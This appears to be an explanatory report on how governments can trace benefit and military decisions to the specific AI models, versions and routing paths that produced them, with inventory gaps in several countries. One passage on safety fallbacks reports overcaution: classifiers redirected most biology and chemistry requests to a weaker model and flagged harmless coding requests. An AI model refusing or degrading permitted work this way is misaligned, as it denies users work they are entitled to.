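# Tracing Government Decisions to Specific AI Models in Multi-Model Systems

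## What does it mean to trace a government decision to a model?

Tracing a government decision to a model means establishing which artificial intelligence model, in which version and with which settings, produced an output that the decision relied on. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that a developer sets by training the model on data. Tracing is usually simple when an agency uses one model for one task. It is harder in a multi-model system, where two or more models contribute to an output in sequence, in parallel or as alternatives. Software in such a system may choose a model separately for each request, and the models may belong to companies that the agency has never dealt with.

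Governments already run such systems. One is the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's intelligence and targeting platform, assembled by the data company Palantir. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, computer-vision models find and label possible targets in drone and satellite video, and a language model from Anthropic helps analysts interpret the results. Palantir's commercial customers can choose their language model from a catalogue. The military had few options on its classified networks, but after a dispute with Anthropic in 2026, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that the department would never again be "single-threaded with any one model".

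Benefit agencies are also bringing AI into their casework. The US Social Security Administration intends to improve its disability determinations partly with a tool for analysing medical language, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reported 367 uses of AI in December 2025 and expects generative AI to take on document intake, classification and preliminary adjudication in disability claims, according to *VA Disability Benefits* by Thomas (2026), the chief scientist of Congress's audit office. Thomas also warned that generative AI can make it hard to identify who is accountable for a decision. This could affect both the staff who process claims and the veterans who appeal.

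### A refused claim

In a hypothetical case, an agency refuses a claim for disability benefit on 3 March 2026. The claimant had sent in a doctor's letter, which one model, the extractor, converted to text. A router, software that chooses the model for each request, then sent the text to either a large or a small language model for summary. A screening filter checked the summary. Another model, the scorer, rated the claim, and a caseworker signed the refusal.

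The agency bought most of this system from an integrator, a company that builds products from other companies' models. The integrator rents the two summary models, and requests to them pass through a gateway, a service between the agency and the model providers. The request's routing path is the ordered list of models that handled the letter on 3 March, each with its version and configuration.

A version is one fixed set of weights, which some providers call a snapshot. The integrator's code may request either a version or an alias, a name that the provider can point to a new version without the customer changing anything. Under Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy*, for example, "mistral-medium-latest" points to the newest generally available version of that model, across generations. Mistral promises not to silently update generally available models, but allows silent updates to models that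 have no guaranteed path to that status. An outsider can't always tell from a name whether it is an alias. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists "claude-sonnet-4-5" as an alias for the most recent dated snapshot, but "claude-sonnet-4-6" as a fixed version.

Configuration covers everything besides the weights that shapes an output: the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany each request), the sampling settings that control randomness, the tools a model can call, the documents it retrieves and the numerical precision of the computation. A model version with fixed weights can therefore behave differently from one month to the next. Anthropic keeps the weights constant for each model identifier but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared answers from June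 and August under a Claude identifier that Anthropic documents as fixed, and found that two veterinary questions had begun to draw refusals. A change in a safety classifier could explain this, but an outside researcher cannot confirm it.

Infrastructure faults can have the same effect. InfoQ (2025), a software news site, reported on three overlapping bugs at Anthropic. One, a routing error, affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 during its worst hour. Another corrupted output on certain servers, and the third was in a compiler. Someone tracing a decision from that period would need to know which servers handled the request, and could not learn this from the model's name.

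### Contained, ran, made a difference

People who ask which model was behind the refusal may have any of three questions in mind, and the evidence for each is different.

Component identification establishes which models a system contains. In the benefit case, the integrator can list an extractor, a large and a small summary model, a filter and a scorer. This list is the same for every claimant and changes only when somebody changes the system, so it cannot show which of the two summary models handled a particular letter.

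Execution attribution establishes which models ran to produce a particular output, and it needs a record from the time of the request. Schmalbach (2026), in *Model Routing as a Trust Problem*, contrasts such records with model cards, the short documents developers write at design time to describe a model's intended uses and test results. A developer cannot learn from model cards or the usual governance frameworks "what route served a particular request at 14:03 on Tuesday". Schmalbach proposes attaching a "route receipt" to each answer, a compact record that can include both the model the customer's software requested and the model that served the request. The two can differ when the request names an alias, or when a second model answers as a fallback because the first is unavailable, too slow or barred by a safety rule.

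Suppose such a record shows that the small model wrote the summary, which left out the doctor's remark that the claimant cannot stand for more than ten minutes. The small model still may not have caused the refusal. The extractor may have misread that line, in which case the small model never received it. The scorer may give so little weight to standing that it would have rated the claim just as low with the remark included. Or the caseworker may have read the whole letter and refused for some other reason. Causal attribution establishes which of the models that ran made a difference to the outcome, and it takes something like an experiment, such as giving the scorer a complete summary and seeing whether the rating changes. *SETA* (2026), a method for locating faults in systems of several models, records which modules ran on an input and separately measures how their outputs shifted when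 the input changed.

A model's general behavior also doesn't establish what it did in a particular case. The integrator might show on test letters that the small model tends to drop remarks about standing and that the scorer then marks the claim down. That would be useful to know about the system, but it wouldn't show whether the small model had anything to do with this claimant's letter.

### What auditors, courts and developers need

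An auditor examines a sample of decisions to learn how a system treats claims in general. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), for example, examined two samples of 80 automated decisions on survivors' benefits. It estimated that at least 8,000 of about 8,100 decisions, or their accompanying letters, had a legal or procedural defect, and that at least 2 percent of the decisions involved improper payments. The VA's system contained no AI model of the kind in the benefit case. It pulled data from scanned documents and applied predefined rules, so a faulty rule causes the same defect in every claim it applies to, and a modest sample is enough to find it.

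A router removes that uniformity. Suppose it sends one claim in ten to the small model, and the small model makes an error in one summary in ten. A sample of 80 claims would then include about eight that the small model summarised, and there is roughly a 43 percent chance that none of those eight summaries would contain an error. The inspectors faced a similar problem. Early tests had pointed to more errors in claims where high blood pressure had contributed to the death, so they drew one of their two samples entirely from such claims. An auditor of the benefit system could likewise draw a separate sample of claims that the small model had summarised, but only if the agency can tell which model ran for each past decision.

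A general rate is of limited use to a court, which has to make a finding about one past decision. The finding must meet a standard of proof, which in many civil cases is more likely than not. If the claimant appeals, the judge needs evidence about this particular letter on 3 March. The router sends nine claims in ten to the large model, so the large model probably ran, but that rate is weak evidence for a finding about one person, and it would be the same for every claimant in the queue.

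The developer, here the integrator, needs to find the faulty part and then every other decision that part affected. Schmalbach illustrates the search with a fictional company whose software summarises contracts. One summary presents an obligation to indemnify as unconditional, although the contract contains an exception. Without a record of how the request was routed, the engineers have many possible causes to investigate, such as the prompt, the retrieval of clauses, a fallback to a smaller model or a corrupted upload. With the record, they can immediately rule out a fallback and a truncated input. They can also see that the model name in their code was an alias, which pointed to a version of 2 March when they tested the product and a version of 18 April when the customer used it. They still need to check whether the clause with the exception reached the model, and to run the older version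 on the same clauses.

Schmalbach offers the story as an illustration and does not measure how often a moved alias causes such faults. The story does show how much of a developer's work is ruling out possible causes. The repair also extends beyond the one contract, since any summary from the April version may lack an exception too. In the benefit case, if the integrator discovers that the small model drops remarks about standing, they have to find every claimant whose letter went to that model, including those who never appealed.

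### Why the version matters as well as the name

Two versions under one product name can judge the same case very differently. The clearest evidence comes from tasks like the scorer's, in which a model gives a grade and a threshold turns it into a verdict. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) asked successive models to rate the same machine-learning conference submissions with the same instructions. The share of papers on the accept side of the threshold fell by 52 percentage points from Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) to Opus 5.5 (September), across 183 papers, and by 53 points from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen, across 60 papers. Random variation was far smaller. When Guo ran each of the four models a second time on about two dozen papers, between one and five papers crossed the threshold.

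The two Opus versions nevertheless ranked 57 papers in a broadly similar order, with a correlation of 0.73. A later version of a scorer could therefore rank claims much as the earlier one did but refuse far more of them, and an agency that checked only the ranking would miss the change.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found a similar effect when 12 models marked student essays. The marks shifted in all five comparisons of an older model with a newer one, once by 133 points on a scale of 1,000. All the models ran on one hosting platform, and the software around them may have differed within each pair, so the weights may not account for the whole shift. Neither Guo nor Sunkavalli studied benefit claims, and an agency's scorer may be narrower and steadier than these models. But if the scorer in the benefit case sits behind an alias that was switched to a different model on 1 March,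 the claimant's letter might have led to a different rating in February, and nobody could tell that from a file that records only the product name.

Providers also withdraw old versions. Partway through Sunkavalli's study, a provider closed off one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4, as a legacy version, and all 12 test requests prepared to check its identity failed. An appeal can take longer than the study did, so by the time of a hearing the agency may know exactly which version rated the claim but be unable to run it.

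### Who answers for the decision

An agency remains legally responsible for a refusal even if the refusal is traced to a model. The Australian Government's *Accountability* guidance advises agencies to set up mechanisms so that the agency or the relevant decision-maker remains responsible for a decision that involves AI, even where the AI only analyses data or recommends an outcome. The Scottish Government's *Principles for using AI* likewise say that people remain responsible and that using AI does not reduce a service's responsibility for its decisions. Holyrood's *National guidance cautions Scottish public sector on AI use* (2026) reported in September that the Scottish guidance also warns against using AI where nobody can explain or properly review the decisions.

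These are guidelines, but federal law requires the VA to tell claimants what evidence it considered and which findings were in their favour. VA officials told the department's Office of Inspector General that automated claims should follow the same legal and procedural guidance as claims that staff decide by hand.

In the benefit case, the claimant appeals against the agency regardless of which summary model ran, and the agency cannot defend the refusal by blaming the integrator. The agency may have a claim against the integrator under their contract, and which part was faulty could matter a great deal to that claim. Tracing is still necessary when a caseworker has signed the decision. Thomas calls a "human in the loop" vital, meaning a person who reviews the system's output and makes the final decision. The caseworker fits that description on paper. Although the agency is still responsible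 for the refusal, a caseworker who saw only a summary without the doctor's remark about standing had no chance to catch the omission.

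## How does a request travel through a multi-model system, and where is the model's identity lost?

At several points in the benefit system, more than one model could handle the doctor's letter, and a person or software picks one. The choice may come from a user's menu, a fixed rule, a learned router, a cascade, failover or a safety rule. For tracing, it matters whether anyone could later work out, without a record, which model was chosen.

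### Menus and fixed rules

The simplest way to route a request is to let the user choose the model. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI tools, offers Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and a government version of Grok. A defence official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text-based work, and wanted staff to be able to choose a model for each task.

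A user who picks a product from a menu knows its name, but one product can have several modes and models. Grok on the portal has auto, fast and expert modes, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, has a similar selector, which Microsoft (2025) lists as launched in its clouds for US civilian and defence agencies. In the default setting, Auto, the software decides how long to reason about each question. Copilot in those clouds uses GPT-5.1 for chat and GPT-5 for reasoning, so an employee who remembers only that "Copilot" drafted a paragraph may not know which model wrote it.

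Software can choose the model by a fixed rule. The integrator might set it to send letters of up to two pages to the small summary model and longer letters to the large one. Anyone who has the letter and the rule can work out years later which model the letter was sent to. But such rules change often, so they need the version that applied on 3 March. Microsoft, which sells an alternative, calls fixed rules brittle and says they need constant retuning as models evolve.

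### Learned routers

The alternative is a router that is itself a trained model. Microsoft sells one through Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. The router reads the whole request, including the system prompt, the user's message, the definitions of any tools and the earlier conversation. It then estimates which language model in its pool would answer best and forwards the request to that model. Microsoft trained the router on hundreds of thousands of examples.

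The customer can set how the router weighs cost against quality. According to Microsoft, Balanced mode picks the cheapest model whose expected quality is within a small range of the best, for example 1 to 2 percent. Cost mode widens the range to perhaps 5 or 6 percent, and Quality mode picks the best model regardless of price. If the router rates a large model at 90 for some letter, a medium one at 89 and a small one at 85, Quality mode picks the large model, Balanced mode the medium one and Cost mode the small one. Microsoft recommends Quality mode for medical summaries, but Balanced is the default. Mode changes take effect within about five minutes.

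To repeat a learned router's choice, an investigator would therefore need not only the letter but also the router itself, its mode and the pool of models it had at the time. That pool can change while the router's version label stays the same. Microsoft's router version "2025-11-18" offered 18 models at first and later 28, and Microsoft has since added GPT-6.1 models and Claude Opus 5.5. According to Microsoft's documentation, new models are added "without changing the version identifier", though two older versions of the router receive no new models.

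In one such change, in August 2026, Microsoft added Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 family to the pool and dropped four end-of-life models, according to InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026). Customers on the default settings got the new pool without redeploying, but customers who had picked their own subset of models did not get the additions. Christos Panagiotidis, a cloud engineer quoted by InfoQ, warned that a new model in the pool can change refusals, answer style and the reliability of structured output even though replies arrive in the same format.

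The router may also change while the pool of models it chooses from stays the same. Microsoft added the router that came with GPT-5 to Copilot, and Cloud Wars quotes OpenAI describing that router as "continuously trained". The same letter sent in February and again in March could go to different models just because the router had changed.

Foundry's router now runs in 28 regions of Microsoft's commercial cloud, which makes it more practical for public bodies that must keep data inside a territory. US agencies may have less access, because Microsoft's feature list for Azure Government, its separate cloud for them, does not mention the router. That list may be out of date, since it marks AI agents as unsupported, but Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) announced an agent service there in September.

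### Cascades and failover

A router chooses a model before any model has answered, whereas a cascade tries a cheap model first and then checks its answer with a rule, a confidence score or another model. If the answer fails the check, a more expensive model handles the request. Suppose the small summary model costs 1 unit per letter, the large one costs 10, and the check rejects one summary in five. The average cost per letter is then 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 units, plus the cost of checking, compared with 10 for sending every letter to the large model.

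In this example, two models run on a fifth of the letters. An investigator can't reliably identify those letters, because on a second run the small model may write a different draft that passes the check. A record that names only the model behind the final summary would also omit the small model's part. That omission matters little if the software discards the rejected draft. But if the software gives the draft to the large model to improve, the large model may work from a text that already lacks the doctor's remark about standing.

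Failover moves a request to a second model when the first is unavailable or too slow. By default, Foundry's router redirects such a request to the next most suitable model. If the customer has chosen a subset of models, the substitute must come from that subset, so Microsoft advises choosing at least two models.

Failover is the hardest of these choices to reconstruct because it depends on the state of some servers during a few seconds on 3 March, which neither the letter nor the settings record. A slow model may also finish its summary after the software has switched to another model. Two providers could then each hold a genuine record of summarising the same letter, although only one summary reached the scorer.

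### Safety fallbacks

A safety rule can also redirect a request to a different model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for misuse. If they flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or as an attempt to copy the model's abilities, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered instead. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened, and reported that it happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

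That figure is an average over all kinds of use. Anthropic had set the classifiers to be cautious, and Fable 5 fell back on most requests related to biology and chemistry. An office that uses it mainly for medical letters could see a much higher rate.

The substitute model now depends on the topic. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Opus 5 answers flagged biology requests and Opus 4.8 answers those about offensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes further fallbacks for Opus 5, so it may be replaced too. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including attached files. A passage about toxicology in a doctor's letter could in principle trigger a switch even if the caseworker typed nothing unusual. In Anthropic's own apps, the conversation then stays on the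 Opus model until the user switches back, so one flagged letter could change which model summarises later letters in that conversation.

Integrators usually reach models through an API, an interface for software, where the fallback is off until the developer configures it. Without the fallback, a blocked request returns the code for a successful response, along with a stop reason. Software that checks only the code could pass an empty or partial summary along the chain.

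A classifier update can change which model answers while the requested model's name stays the same. Anthropic updated the biology classifier on its own platform on 6 August 2026, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow. Until those clouds had the update, two agencies could have sent the same letter to Fable 5 through different platforms and received answers from different models. An earlier classifier update, made when Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 after a suspension, flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

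Users know about a fallback only if the provider tells them. Fable 5 launched with an invisible safeguard for requests about developing advanced language models. After complaints, Anthropic's developer account, ClaudeDevs, announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 (*Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*).

### One name, several models

Even when nobody redirects the request, the name on record may not identify the model, because each layer between the caseworker and the model can use its own name for it. The caseworker's screen might show "summary assistant", while the integrator's code uses "summary-default". The gateway translates that into a provider's alias, and the provider points the alias at a version. With Foundry's router, the request carries a deployment name chosen by the customer, and only the reply contains the name of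 a model, such as "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07". A gateway that copies the requested name into the reply to keep older software working would erase the only name that identifies the model.

Version labels vary in quality too. In Microsoft's list of the models behind the router, most of OpenAI's models have dated versions, while Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.7 and several others are listed as version "1". Different names can also refer to the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts to approved partners, is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with different safeguards, so two names in two files don't prove that two sets of weights were used.

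During a staged rollout, two versions of a model answer under the same name at the same time. The provider sends a small share of requests to the new version, watches for faults and gradually raises the share. A request's timestamp can therefore indicate only how likely it is that each version answered. If the provider instead moves the alias to the new version all at once, the timestamp shows whether the request came before or after the switch, and so which version answered it.

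Configuration changes are easy to overlook because the model's name stays correct. If the integrator rewrites the system prompt to ask for shorter summaries, the same weights may start leaving out details. With a learned router, the new prompt may also change which model runs, because the router uses the prompt to estimate difficulty.

A setting in the request may not take effect. Foundry's router, for instance, ignores temperature, the main setting for randomness, whenever it selects one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models. Even if an agency can prove that it always requests low randomness, it can't be sure that the model applied the setting.

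A change in numerical precision is harder to notice. Companies often store a model's weights with fewer bits per number to make it cheaper to run. A 16-bit number can take up to 65,536 values and an 8-bit number up to 256, so converting from 16 to 8 bits rounds the weights and can occasionally change a word in the output. The Llama model in Foundry's pool has "FP8" in its name, for 8-bit floating point. Another host could serve an 8-bit copy under the model's ordinary name, and an agency that switched hosts for a better price might not notice.

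These uncertainties multiply with agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps, using tools and sometimes calling other agents. Foundry's router can pick a different model for each step, so a five-step task with three candidate models per step has 3⁵ = 243 possible sequences of models. If the agent uses tools from Microsoft's agent service, the router chooses only among OpenAI's models, so adding a tool can change the candidates. When one company's agent hands a subtask to another company's, it may get back only the finished text, with no list of the models that produced it. Benefit offices could soon face these problems, as Microsoft suggests using agents for case management in its government cloud.

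### Maven Smart System and GenAI.mil

The Maven Smart System's computer-vision detectors put a yellow box around each possible target, and a user can confirm or correct the label. The system combines these detections with other intelligence on a single map. US Central Command's deployment drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, and the number has grown since.

Once the user selects a target, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, and can order the strike from the same screen. CSIS does not say whether the algorithm is a trained model or a set of written rules. If it is a set of rules, no model ranked the assets, and an investigator should ask which version of the rules was used.

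Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP) connects language models to Maven's data. CSIS describes three of its tools. Maven Threads works with documents that users upload, Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants, and Maven Logic lets people build and release language-model functions without writing code. Palantir has also shown an outside company's detections being fed into Maven, where an AIP agent could answer questions about them. In that case, the analyst reads one answer that depends on at least two models, possibly from different companies.

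Any claim about which model was behind a strike depends on how the system divides the work. Claude was the language model in Maven when the war with Iran began. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* reports that it did not directly recommend targets and acted more as an interface that helped to synchronise the other modules. Maven's functions for fusing data and assessing damage are older than any large language model. CSIS cites Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, who describes a larger role in which language models find patterns across thousands of detections and help to develop courses of action. These accounts are compatible, since a model that never names a target can still affect which detections an analyst looks at. Given both accounts, it is unsafe to infer from Claude's presence in Maven that it chose a particular target.

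Since the Pentagon removed Claude, Maven's users have had several language models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Emil Michael said in September that users liked newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Sankar added that the people who build AI applications pick the models. An officer might therefore choose a model when building a function in Maven Logic, and an analyst who runs the function months later may never learn which model the officer chose.

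GenAI.mil has a simpler structure. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors, with Gemini as the first product. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Mil and Grok were added on 31 August 2026. The portal handles sensitive but unclassified work. One official told Vincent that it had no API access and that they could not build agents on it. Users choose a company's product themselves, so tracing can begin with a person who knows which product they opened, even if they don't know the version.

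That advantage disappears when people combine answers. The Air Force Personnel Center promotes the wider choice of products as a chance to get "a first, second and third opinion". Someone who asks all three products and pastes the best sentences into one memo has built a multi-model system by hand. Each company's records might show its own product's answer, but none would show which sentences the author kept.

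### Twelve paths for one letter

In the benefit case, suppose that on 3 March a letter can reach different models or versions at three steps. The extractor's developer is rolling out a new version in stages, and one letter in five goes to it. The router sends nine letters in ten to the large summary model, but that model is unavailable for 2 percent of all letters, and a fallback handles those. The scorer's provider began moving its alias to a new version on 1 March, server by server, and 70 percent of requests now go to the new version.

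| Stage | What could have run | Share of letters |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor | Old or new version | 80% or 20% |
| Summary | Large, small or fallback model | 88%, 10% or 2% |
| Scorer | Old or new version | 30% or 70% |

These alternatives give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 possible paths on one day, all with the same router, filter and prompts. If the three choices are independent, the most common path is the old extractor, the large summary model and the new scorer, with a probability of 0.80 × 0.88 × 0.70, or about 49 percent. The best guess about the path of this claimant's letter is therefore slightly more likely to be wrong than right. About one letter in 830 takes the rarest path, through the new extractor, the fallback and the old scorer.

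If the integrator adds a cascade in which the large model sometimes revises the small model's draft, there are four ways to produce a summary, and the number of paths through the system rises to 16. Changing the scorer's prompt at midday would double that to 32.

The integrator's inventory for the original system has seven entries for these three stages: two extractors, three summary models and two scorers. Even an accurate inventory can leave all 12 paths possible. A record of only the summary model reduces them to four, because either extractor and either scorer could still have run. A complete log of the version that ran at each stage for this letter leaves one path.

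## Can governments say today which models they use?

An accurate inventory of the benefit system would still leave 12 possible paths for one letter. Many public bodies don't have an accurate inventory of the AI they already run. This became clear in 2026, when politicians, auditors and reporters began asking for these inventories.

### The order to remove Claude

In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on using its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. At the time no other AI company had models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The Pentagon told its commands and contractors to remove all of Anthropic's products, by a deadline that kept changing.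 They first had to find those products, so the order tested on a large scale whether they could identify the AI components in their systems.

| Order | Date in 2026 | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's public announcement | 27 February | 27 August |
| First memo from the Pentagon's chief information officer | 6 March | 2 September |
| Second memo from the same official | 2 April | 29 September |
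| Air Force Research Laboratory's notice to contractors | 9 July | Report by 1 August, remove by 1 September |

The chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, allowed 180 days in each memo. CBS News obtained the first, and a senior Pentagon official confirmed that it was genuine. The first memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical work with no viable alternative. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) revealed the second memo, which is almost identical to the first but no longer describes Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

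Passing the order down took much of the time. The Air Force issued its own version, less than a page long, on 21 May, seven weeks after the second memo. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which funds and manages military research, wrote to its contractors seven weeks after that, although some had apparently heard earlier. It asked them to find every use of Anthropic in their systems and report it on an online form within 23 days.

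A contractor cannot always tell whether its own software depends on Anthropic. Breaking Defense points out that software companies subcontract to and partner with each other, so the dependence may not be obvious to an application's users. Suppose a contractor's logistics program includes a document-search tool from a second company, which rents Claude through a cloud platform. The contractor's invoices name the search company, not Anthropic. Its staff have never opened Claude, and a search of their computers for Anthropic's software would find nothing. The contractor has to ask its supplier, who may have to ask another supplier.

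The answer can also go out of date. Microsoft added Claude Opus 4.8 to the default pool of its Foundry router in August, so a company that had searched its systems in July could have gained a new Anthropic model after filing its report.

Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* cited two unnamed people in early March who said that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting platform, used multiple prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's Claude code. One of them said that Palantir would have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of its software. If Claude helped write some of those workflows, they could remain in Maven after it stopped using Claude. A list of the models running in Maven would then correctly omit Claude, even though some of Claude's work was still in use. AFRL asked about "products or services provided by Anthropic", and it is unclear whether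 that includes a prompt that Claude drafted for Palantir.

### Had Maven moved?

By September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, was describing the removal as nearly finished. He said that about 90 percent of classified work had moved, and that everything in Maven and Palantir's other systems had moved "months ago", Vincent reports. Palantir's Shyam Sankar agreed in a television interview on 11 October, saying "It's already been replaced" and that the change had no operational impact, according to Stan.

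But *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026), a commentary of 26 October, said it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, and cited media reports indicating that it was struggling to remove Claude from mission-critical systems. The two reports it links to date from March, so they are poor evidence against a statement made in September. Michael and Sankar are in a better position to know, but both have an interest in describing the change as smooth, and the public has only their word for it.

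The 90 percent figure is also hard to interpret. It could refer to systems, contracts or the volume of requests, and calculating any of these shares would require a complete list of where Claude had been running. AFRL had given its contractors until 1 August to report their uses. Any use that nobody had found would be missing from the total, making the share look higher than it was.

Even if both men are right, anyone tracing an output from Maven needs to know when the change happened. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, who heads digital and AI work at the Pentagon, said on 17 March that the military would need over a month even to begin moving off the Anthropic products then in use in operations in Iran. The move therefore probably began in late April at the earliest. On 10 June The Next Web's *Anthropic's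 CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) still described Maven as a platform that runs Claude. Michael's "months ago", said on 10 September, suggests the work ended by about July. An outsider could not tell which company's language model had contributed to a target assessment from May, and Maven may have used several for part of the transition.

Hegseth's designation of Anthropic rested on two laws, and the courts have ruled differently on each. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The second ruling left Anthropic barred from military contracts.

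### Asking the British government

The UK government has no complete count of its AI tools. Ian Murray, a technology minister, told an MP on 24 February that "there is no single mandated reporting mechanism that centrally tallies every operational tool", according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). Eleven days earlier, another questioner had asked whether the government kept or planned a register of AI systems. In a reply also reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Murray pointed to the transparency records that departments publish about algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions or deal with the public.

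These records cover tools, and a tool can outlast several of its models. If the benefit agency had published a record in 2025 that named the scorer's model, the record would have become wrong when the provider began moving the alias on 1 March 2026. The agency could have corrected it only after noticing the move.

Without a central list, an MP has to ask each department. In November, Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked at least two departments whether they used any open-weight models from developers based in China. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model because its developer publishes the weights. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays disability benefits, replied that it "does not use" such models from China (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

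The Foreign Office gave a narrower reply on 2 December, recorded in UK Parliament's *China* (2026). Spencer had asked what the department uses, and it said that it does not make Chinese open-weight generative models "available to staff on our cloud platforms". The reply does not cover non-generative models, or any model inside a product the department has bought, such as a translation service or a tool for sorting letters. The department may use no Chinese models of either kind, but the reply does not rule them out.

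The Department for Work and Pensions ruled out more, which would have required more information. Open-weight models are a difficult case because a company can download one, train it further on its own data and sell the result under a new name. If the integrator in the benefit case had built its small summary model that way, the caseworker would see the name "summary assistant", and the agency's contract might mention only the integrator's product. The agency could truthfully deny using a given open-weight model only if it had asked the integrator what the product was made from. Neither department explained in its reply how it had checked.

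The UK Ministry of Defence does not centrally track the use of AI in policy documents and relies on individuals to verify what the AI produces. The journalist Richard Thomas (2026) reported this in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, based on a freedom of information request. If a policy paper turned out to contain an invented fact, the ministry would have to start by asking the people who wrote it which AI they had used.

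### What public inventories leave out

US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has one of the most closely studied. In January 2026 the inventory listed more than 200 uses, nearly 37 percent more than in July 2025, according to FedScoop (2026). ICE, the department's immigration enforcement agency, had added 25 uses, almost doubling its total. Law enforcement was the most common purpose across the department, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

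Outsiders have had one good opportunity to check such a list against internal records. Three advocacy groups, Just Futures Law, Pangea Legal Services and Mijente, obtained documents from ICE through freedom of information litigation. According to an essay in Lawfare, the documents show that the agency ran about 42 AI tools in May 2024, while its public inventory listed 23. Counting rules may explain some of the difference, since an agency can group several tools under one use or treat a tool as exempt. The public could not have known about the difference from the inventory alone. The figures are now more than two years old.

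The department posted a revised list in July, which the White House budget office had wanted by 3 April (FedScoop, 2026). One observer, Tom Bowman, gave DHS credit for revisiting the inventory at all "rather than just letting it gather dust for a year". Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) were harsher in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, published on the legal site Just Security in October. They concluded that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the minimal transparency standards set by the Trump administration.

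An inventory could list every system and still not name the models. DHS AI Explorer, an unofficial copy of the department's inventory, reproduces an entry for a system that extracts addresses from criminal records such as rap sheets and warrants. Immigration officers review the addresses before using them. The entry names the vendor (Palantir), the system's cloud service and the date it went into operation (7 June 2025), but describes the models only as "commercially available large language models".

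The system does much the same work as the extractor in the benefit case. Suppose it misread a house number on a warrant and officers went to the wrong door. The resident's lawyer could learn from the entry to start with Palantir, but not which company's model had read the warrant or whether the same model had been reading warrants since June 2025. The inventory has this fault because it counts uses of AI rather than models. It would list the benefit system on one line, with the integrator as vendor, however many models the system contained.

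State governments also have trouble tracking their suppliers' AI use. Route Fifty's *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) reports that New York State's inventory leaves out the Office of Children and Family Services, although the office has publicised a subcontractor's use of AI software to monitor and train its caseworkers. The inventory also omits chatbots at at least seven county social services departments, which work closely with the state office responsible for disability assistance. A claimant might therefore talk to a county chatbot that isn't on the state's list.

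Auditors in New South Wales, Australia, examined AI governance at ten state agencies that make significant use of AI. All ten kept an AI register. Only four recorded the AI they had formally assessed, and the rest of their AI use was not in any inventory, according to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*. Agencies told the auditors that staff also used generative tools without authorisation, which would be especially hard to list.

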